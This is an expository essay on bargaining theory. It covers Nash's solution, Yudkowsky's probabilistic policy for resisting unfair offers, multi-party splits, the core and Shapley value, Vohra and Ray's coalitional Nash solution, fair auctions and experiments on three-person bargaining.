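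This flexibility makes complete breakdown less likely than between people with fixed principles. Pairs who bargained received 95 per cent of the available money on average when they could chat and exchange offers, but only 72 per cent when they had to name their demands without talking. Agreements reached by exchanging offers were closest to equal gain 52 per cent of the time. Nash's solution also gives equal gain when utility is proportional to money, but the frequency of these agreements is weak evidence that people think equal gain fairest, because it always lies between the other two rules and so is the natural compromise.

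### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Ada and Ben could also compromise by averaging their claims. Ada thinks she should get 80 dollars and Ben thinks she should get 25, so she would get 52.50. But if she had claimed 100, she would have gotten 62.50. Averaging therefore rewards exaggeration, as does any rule that gives people more for claiming more.

Yudkowsky, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), proposed that a party should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than it would have had under the fair agreement. In his example, you think payoffs of 12 each are fair, the other side thinks 11 for you and 13 for them is fair, and both get 8 without cooperation. Accepting 11 for you and 13 for them would reward the other side for its view of fairness. You could instead accept 10 for you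 and 11 for them, which gives them less than the 12 you consider fair but still leaves both of you with more than 8.

He later presented a version that uses probability. Suppose Ada and Ben are again dividing 100 dollars, Ben thinks 50–50 is fair, and Ada offers him 40. If he accepts with a probability just under 5/6, Ada gets slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 dollars on average, so she gains nothing by asking for more than half. In general, Ben accepts an offer below 50 with a probability just under 50 divided by what Ada would keep. The table gives the average payoffs in dollars, Ada's first, for this policy, for always accepting, and for refusing anything under 50.

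| Ada's offer to Ben | Always accept | Refuse anything under 50 | Accept some of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| 40 | 60–40 | 0–0 | 50–33 |
| 20 | 80–20 | 0–0 | 50–12.50 |
| 1 | 99–1 | 0–0 | 50–0.50 |

If Ben always accepts and Ada knows it, she'll offer him 1 dollar. Refusing low offers, whether always or only some of the time, gives a selfish Ada a reason to offer 50. Always refusing gives her a much stronger reason, since a low offer would leave her with nothing. But if Ada makes a low offer anyway, by mistake or because she thinks it fair, refusing only some of the time is better for Ben, who still gets 33 dollars on average instead of nothing.

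The policy works only if Ada believes Ben will follow it. Once she has offered 40, he would do better to accept, so his refusal raises the same commitment problem as Nash's threats. Yudkowsky avoided the problem by imagining parties who know each other's source code, as two computer programs might, but people have to rely on reputation.

Ben also has to consider what Ada can get elsewhere if he refuses. If she could get 20 dollars and he still thinks 50–50 is fair, he has to accept her offer of 40 dollars with a probability below 75 per cent, or she will expect to do at least as well as with an even split. Other people's policies matter too if Ada can't tell whom she is dealing with. If she gets nothing after a refusal and one person in ten accepts any offer, the rest have to accept 40 dollars with a probability below about 81 per cent to make the offer unprofitable for her.

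The policy is costly when both sides are sincere. Suppose Ada honestly believes that she should get 60 dollars. If she proposes 60–40, they fail to agree one time in six and lose about 17 dollars on average. If Ben proposes 50–50 and Ada follows the same policy, she accepts just under 80 per cent of the time, and they lose 20 dollars on average. The fruit pickers lose far more, because Ben thinks Ada deserves only 25 dollars and so accepts her proposal of 80–20 about 31 per cent of the time.

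In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each person gets what the other thinks they deserve. With claims of 60 and 50, Ada gets 50 dollars, Ben gets 40, and they lose only 10. Neither can gain by exaggerating, because each person's view affects only the other's payoff. But this also lets Ada lower Ben's payoff without reducing her own, out of spite or to threaten him. Other commenters therefore preferred to keep at least a small penalty. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, generalised Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

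None of these rules determines which division is fair. Yudkowsky assumed that each party already had a definition of fairness, which he called "magical", and asked only how to act on it. Ben could use the same policy to enforce a 90–10 split in his own favour by accepting an offer of 50 dollars with a probability below 20 per cent. A selfish Ada who believed him would do best to offer him 90. If Ada thinks 50–50 is fair and follows the policy too, she accepts his 90–10 proposal just under 56 per cent of the time, so he averages slightly less than the 50 dollars he would get by proposing an even split.

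## Does the symmetric split survive with three or more parties?

Suppose Cara joins Ada and Ben, and the three have 120 dollars to divide. Each one's utility is proportional to money. If nobody can gain unless all three agree, they face a "pure bargaining problem", as Serrano calls it in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (2004). Budget talks among countries that each have a veto are another example.

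Nash's solution extends directly to this case, as the agreement with the largest product of all the parties' gains. As before, any two people's gains have the largest product when they are equal, so the product for all three is largest when each person gets 40 dollars. With *n* parties and *M* dollars, party *i* gets

*x*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + (*M* − *d*₁ − … − *d*ₙ)/*n*.

If Ada could get 30 dollars without an agreement, the surplus would be 90, and she would get 60 and the others 30 each. When the parties are interchangeable, each gets 1/*n* of the total.

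### Replacing the disputed axiom

With larger groups, the Nash solution can be derived without independence of irrelevant alternatives, the most criticised of Nash's axioms. Terje Lensberg proved in *Stability and the Nash solution* (1988) that an axiom proposed by Harsanyi can replace it. The other axioms are efficiency, scale invariance and anonymity, which means the parties' names don't affect the outcome.

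Harsanyi's axiom of multilateral stability applies a bargaining rule first to a whole group and then to some of its members, with the others' payoffs fixed at what the first agreement gave them. Those members must get the same payoffs both times. If Ada leaves with her 40 dollars, for example, Ben and Cara should have no reason to reopen their agreement about the other 80.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails this test. Suppose Cara can use only 60 dollars. The solution gives Ada and Ben 48 each and Cara 24, which is 40 per cent of the most that each could gain. If Ada leaves with her 48, Ben and Cara have 72 to divide. Ben can get at most 72 instead of 120, while Cara can still get up to 60, so the rule gives Ben about 39 and Cara about 33. Cara gains about 9 dollars only because Ada left. Nash's solution gives all three 40 dollars, before and after Ada leaves. It always passes the test,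 because if Ben and Cara could raise the product of their gains while Ada's stayed fixed, they would also raise the product of all three, which Nash's solution already maximizes.

The axiom requires almost nothing when there are only two people, because fixing Ada's payoff leaves Ben with nobody to bargain with. It leads to Nash's solution for two people only because we can treat their problem as what remains of a larger one after everyone else's payoffs are fixed. It also doesn't explain why the split should be symmetric, because the proof still assumes anonymity.

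### Who counts as a party?

Now suppose Ben and Cara appoint one negotiator to speak for both of them. That leaves two parties, so each side gets 60 dollars, and Ben and Cara end up with 30 each instead of 40. This is odd because people usually join forces to get a better deal. Harsanyi noticed the result, which economists call the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox.

The paradox arises because merging removes a factor from the product. Ben and Cara each have a gain and a chance to refuse when they bargain separately, but they share a single gain and a single chance to refuse when they bargain as one.

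Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, studied a weighted Nash solution for parties who are already divided into groups. When the parties share a sum of money, each group gets the same amount and divides it equally among its members. With *p* groups, a member of a group of *c* people has a weight of 1/(*pc*), so Ada's weight is 1/2, and Ben's and Cara's are 1/4 each. Economists had proposed several other solutions for groups in more general games, and Bergantiños and colleagues proved that five of them reduce to this one in pure bargaining problems. The paradox therefore arises under those five as well.

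A result Kalai published in 1977 has the opposite effect. Suppose Ada and Ben share a flat and have to divide 120 minutes of music between jazz, which she likes, and classical, which he likes. Each person's utility is the number of minutes they enjoy, so Nash's solution is 60 minutes of each. Then Cara, who also likes classical, moves in. If classical gets *c* minutes, Ben and Cara each gain *c*, and the product of the three gains is *c*²(120 − *c*), which is largest when *c* is 80.

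Adding Cara raised the weight on classical music from 1/2 to 2/3. Kalai showed more generally that if we replace each of two parties with several copies who all get the same payoff, Nash's solution with equal weights becomes a weighted solution to the original problem, with weights proportional to the numbers of copies. Unequal weights can therefore come from treating people equally when one side has more of them.

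Both results rely on symmetry, but one applies it to negotiators and the other to people. An arbitrator who owes people equal treatment has good reason to count people, since appointing a spokesman doesn't change what Ben and Cara deserve. Someone predicting the outcome has to know how the talks work. Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, analysed a procedure in which people keep an equal chance to make proposals after they join a group. Each group's weight then equals its size, so Ben and Cara get 80 dollars between them, as they did separately. Under this procedure, the paradox disappears in all convex games, in which a person adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one.

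Rogna (2019), in *Coalition Formation and Bargaining Protocols*, surveys many coalition bargaining procedures and finds that even minor differences between them can change how the parties divide the gains. The symmetry axiom gives no basis for choosing among these procedures, because it takes the list of parties as given.

### When two people can manage without the third

People can gain by joining forces if their group could earn something without the others. Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cara can still make 120 dollars together, but Ada and Ben can make 100 without Cara. Every other group makes nothing.

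An equal split of 40–40–40 gives Ada and Ben 80 dollars in total, but they could leave and take 50 each. The equal split is therefore outside the core, which consists of the divisions that give Ada and Ben at least 100 in total. Cara can get at most 20 in the core, which is the amount she adds. The core includes 50–50–20 and 60–60–0. It also includes 100–0–20, since neither Ada nor Ben can make anything alone. Serrano remarks that the core "has nothing to do with fairness".

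Lloyd Shapley proposed a more even-handed rule in 1953. It treats the parties as if they arrive one at a time, with each receiving whatever it adds to the total on arrival. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it would receive across all possible orders of arrival.

| Order of arrival | Ada adds | Ben adds | Cara adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben, Cara | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Ada, Cara, Ben | 0 | 120 | 0 |
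| Ben, Ada, Cara | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Ben, Cara, Ada | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara, Ada, Ben | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Cara, Ben, Ada | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 56.7 | 56.7 | 6.7 |

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with all four properties that Lu and Stancsics (2024) list in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*. It distributes the whole total, gives equal payoffs to parties who contribute equally to every coalition, and gives nothing to a party who adds nothing to any coalition. If two games are combined into one, each party's payoffs combine in the same way.

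We can also apply Nash's idea to the core by choosing the division with the largest product of gains, which is 50–50–20. Both rules treat Ada and Ben alike, as symmetry requires, but they give Cara very different amounts. Symmetry doesn't determine her share, because nobody else is in her position.

The difference between the core and the Shapley value can be much larger. If Ada could make the full 120 dollars with either of the others, the core would give her everything, while the Shapley value would give her 80 and the others 20 each. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of countries negotiating a coherent set of agreements. The core is empty unless some countries are indispensable, and then they get the entire surplus, while the Shapley value spreads the gains more widely.

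### Should we subtract what a pair could earn?

Since Nash's solution subtracts individual disagreement payoffs, it may seem natural to also subtract the 100 dollars that Ada and Ben could make as a pair. Splitting the other 20 dollars evenly between the pair and Cara would then give Ada and Ben 55 dollars each and Cara 10.

Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, reject this extension. Their solution also subtracts each individual's disagreement payoff, but it uses what a coalition could earn to limit the possible agreements. When each coalition's alternatives are fixed in advance, the solution is the division in the core with the largest product of gains. The table compares it with the other two rules as the pair's alternative improves.

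| Ada and Ben can make without Cara | Largest product in the core | Shapley value | Pair's alternative subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40–40–40 | 40–40–40 | 30–30–60 |
| 60 | 40–40–40 | 50–50–20 | 45–45–30 |
| 80 | 40–40–40 | 53.3–53.3–13.3 | 50–50–20 |
| 100 | 50–50–20 | 56.7–56.7–6.7 | 55–55–10 |
| 120 | 60–60–0 | 60–60–0 | 60–60–0 |

Under Vohra and Ray's solution, the pair's alternative makes no difference until it exceeds the 80 dollars that Ada and Ben would get from an equal split. This resembles the rule for outside options in the alternating-offers model. The top row of the last column also shows the joint-bargaining paradox.

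Vohra and Ray derive their solution from Nash's axioms and a new axiom about ties. If two agreements are equally good and no coalition would block either, then for each agreement there must be some way to scale up everyone's payoffs, with the threats unchanged, that keeps that agreement acceptable. They consider this axiom natural and weak, but it is enough to rule out solutions that partly subtract coalitions' alternatives.

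They use the result to question a common moral reading of splitting the difference, in which each side keeps what is its own and the two share the rest. They argue that subtracting disagreement payoffs is a technical consequence of scale invariance, because the zero of a person's utility is arbitrary. That gives no reason to subtract what a coalition could earn, so they call the moral reading "fragile". They suggest instead that a group should get as close to equal payoffs as it can without driving any coalition away.

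Their argument shows that Nash's formula is no evidence for the moral reading, but someone could hold that reading for other reasons, such as Ada's claim to money she saved honestly. The egalitarian alternative also fits their mathematics best when individual disagreement payoffs are zero, since their solution still subtracts those payoffs.

### Can equal parties get unequal shares?

In the main version of their theory, Vohra and Ray assume that a coalition that left would divide its earnings by the same rule as everyone else, so Ada and Ben would take 50 dollars each. A division then survives as long as one of them gets at least 50, because that person has no reason to leave. Of the surviving divisions, 50–35–35 and 35–50–35 have the largest product. Ada and Ben are interchangeable, yet one gets 15 dollars more than the other. The rule accepts both divisions, so it doesn't favour either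 of them.

Ben might object to getting 35 and offer Ada 55 of the 100 dollars if she leaves with him. Both would gain, but Vohra and Ray's theory excludes the offer because the pair would share equally after leaving. Excluding it is plausible if Ada and Ben are committed to equality, but less so if they are purely self-interested. When they can make any deal they like, only divisions in the core are safe from such offers.

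An equal split can fail even when all three people are interchangeable. Suppose that the three can make 120 dollars together and any two can make 96 without the third. If they split the 120 dollars 40–40–40, any pair could leave and get 48 each. Every division leaves some pair with less than 96, so the core is empty. Vohra and Ray's solution gives two people 48 dollars and the third 24, and any of the three can be the one who gets 24. Drawing lots for the small share would give each person an average of 40, but two of them would still do better to leave before the draw.

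Whether the equal split survives also depends on how the others react to a departure. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, three identical firms can form a cartel. Scaled to convenient numbers, the cartel earns 36, or 12 per firm. If one firm left and the other two stayed together, it would earn 16. The other two would earn only 8 each, but they would get 9 each by separating. Every firm would then earn 9, so no firm gains by leaving and the equal split survives.

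In another example, three identical countries cooperate to reduce pollution. Sharing the benefits equally gives each about 3.46. If one leaves, the other two still gain by cooperating, and the country that left gets about 3.50 because it also benefits from their cleaner air. No division of the benefits, equal or unequal, can keep all three countries in the agreement, because each would need at least 3.50 and the total is too small to give them that.

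### The most equal stable division

In an auction, nobody can gain anything without the seller. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) starts from a case in which the seller still got nothing. In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission sold broadcast frequencies to mobile carriers. In the stage that decided which frequencies each winner would get in one area, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid a total of 12.2 million dollars and paid nothing. The pricing rule charges buyers only for the losses their presence causes other buyers. But Dish Network had bid about 237,000 dollars for a block that U.S. Cellular received, so Dish and the government could both have gained from a side deal.

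Maniyar looks for the most equal division in the core, counting the seller as a party. One division Lorenz-dominates another with the same total if the worst-off person gets at least as much, the two worst-off together get at least as much, and so on. For example, 40–40–20 dominates 50–30–20. Many divisions can't be compared this way, so a core may have no most equal member.

In November 2026, Maniyar proved that there is exactly one such split when the buyers are substitutes, meaning that removing any group of buyers reduces the total by at least the sum of the reductions from removing each member alone. In that split, everyone gets the same amount, except that no buyer gets more than he or she adds to the total.

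An equal division between a seller and several buyers is stable only if each buyer adds at least an equal share of the total value. Suppose a seller has three identical licences, and two buyers want one each, which they value at 10 and 8. The standard pricing rule gives the buyers 10 and 8 and the seller nothing, but the most equal stable division gives each of the three 6. Now suppose a seller has two different goods. One buyer values the first at 60, and two others value the second at 40 and 30. The total value is 100, to which the buyers add 60, 10 and 0 respectively. The most equal stable division gives the seller and the first buyer 45 each, the second buyer 10 and the third nothing.

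Among the stable divisions (the core), the most equal one also has the largest product of gains, so here Nash's criterion and the aim of helping the worst off select the same division. The same caps on payoffs lead to 50–50–20 for Ada, Ben and Cara.

The caps are still open to objection. In the second example, the second buyer adds only 10 instead of 40 because of competition from the third, who gets nothing for it. Maniyar also shows that an auction in which buyers always do best to state their true values can't generally produce this division. He instead constructs a bargaining game that does, but the players must know the values in advance.

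### Parties who cannot communicate

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers bargaining among many agents in parts of the universe too far apart to affect one another. They care about what happens elsewhere, so they could all gain if each worked partly towards the others' goals. They can't exchange offers or enforce a deal, but an agent that reasons much as the others do can treat its own choice as evidence of theirs. Treutlein gives the example of two artificial agents with identical source code, each of which can expect the other to cooperate if it does so itself.

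The agents still have to choose a compromise. Treutlein uses an equilibrium concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which each party's action is best given what that action indicates about everyone else's. He proves that every outcome all the agents prefer to an ordinary equilibrium is also an equilibrium in this sense. As in the demand game, many compromises are therefore possible, and the definition doesn't select one.

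Treutlein prefers Nash's solution to maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities on a common scale, which can leave some agents worse off than if they had not cooperated. He also proposes it as a focal point, because agents who can't talk could each find it by reasoning from plausible axioms. This is close to Schelling's conjecture about why people find Nash's point compelling. But an agent who found Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms more plausible would aim for a different compromise whenever the parties' positions differed enough.

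The agents must also assume the same disagreement point, even though they hold no talks that could fail. One candidate is the outcome when everyone pursues only their own goals. Another is the outcome of Nash's game of threats, which can lead to a compromise that leaves some agents worse off than not cooperating.

Treutlein also shows that some agents can do better by leaving Nash's compromise and cooperating only with one another. If each agent's effects on the others simply add up, a stable compromise always exists as long as a breakaway group expects outsiders to respond in the way that is worst for the group while still pursuing their own goals efficiently. If the group instead expects outsiders to go back to acting separately, there may be no stable compromise, because cooperation between two agents can harm a third. Nash's solution is a reasonable candidate for a focal point, but the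 agents would also need matching beliefs about all of this.

### Experiments with an indispensable player

Lu and Stancsics tested how three people who can talk freely divide their gains. They gave 144 students in Zurich five minutes to chat and agree on a division of up to 100 points. In three of the four versions, one player was indispensable. All three players together could make 100 points, that player and one other could make 10, 30 or 90 depending on the version, and every other group made nothing. Students who had done better on an earlier task were more likely to get the indispensable role.

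The table shows the indispensable player's predicted and average actual payoffs. The nucleolus is a solution that maximizes the smallest margin by which any coalition's payoff exceeds what it could earn by itself.

| Points a pair could make | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Vohra and Ray's main solution | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 34 |
| 30 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 35 |
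| 90 | 63.3 | 90 | 45 | 41 |

The equal split was the most common outcome in every version. When a pair could make only 10 or 30 points, no pair could beat an equal share by leaving, and some players made this argument in the chat. When a pair could make 90, the indispensable player got about 6.5 points more than in the 10-point version, which still left them far below the 80 or more that the core requires. The indispensable player got more than 50 only by leaving one of the others out, often in the last seconds of the round.

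In the fourth version, two of the three players were both needed to make the 100 points, and the third added nothing. The core, the Shapley value and the nucleolus all assign the third player zero, but that player got 20 points on average and received nothing in only 12 of 60 rounds.

Vohra and Ray's main solution comes closest to these averages. In the fourth version, it gives the third player 25 points, but it splits the rest 50 to 25 between the two necessary players, who usually got equal amounts in the experiment. The averages seem to come from a mixture of equal splits and harder bargains rather than from people following the solution.

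Lu and Stancsics contrast their results with a 1977 experiment by Murnighan and Roth, in which the indispensable player could make the full amount with either of the others. Its results were close to the Shapley value, which gives that player two thirds. Murnighan and Roth also found that the player got less when the participants could communicate more. In Lu and Stancsics's experiment, participants could write whatever they liked, and leaving somebody out always reduced the total in the three main versions. Either difference could explain why Lu and Stancsics's participants shared more equally.

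In a survey afterwards, the Zurich students strongly supported the principle that interchangeable players should get equal payoffs. But when a pair could make 90 points, the two weaker players sometimes competed to offer the indispensable player a better deal, and the loser got nothing.
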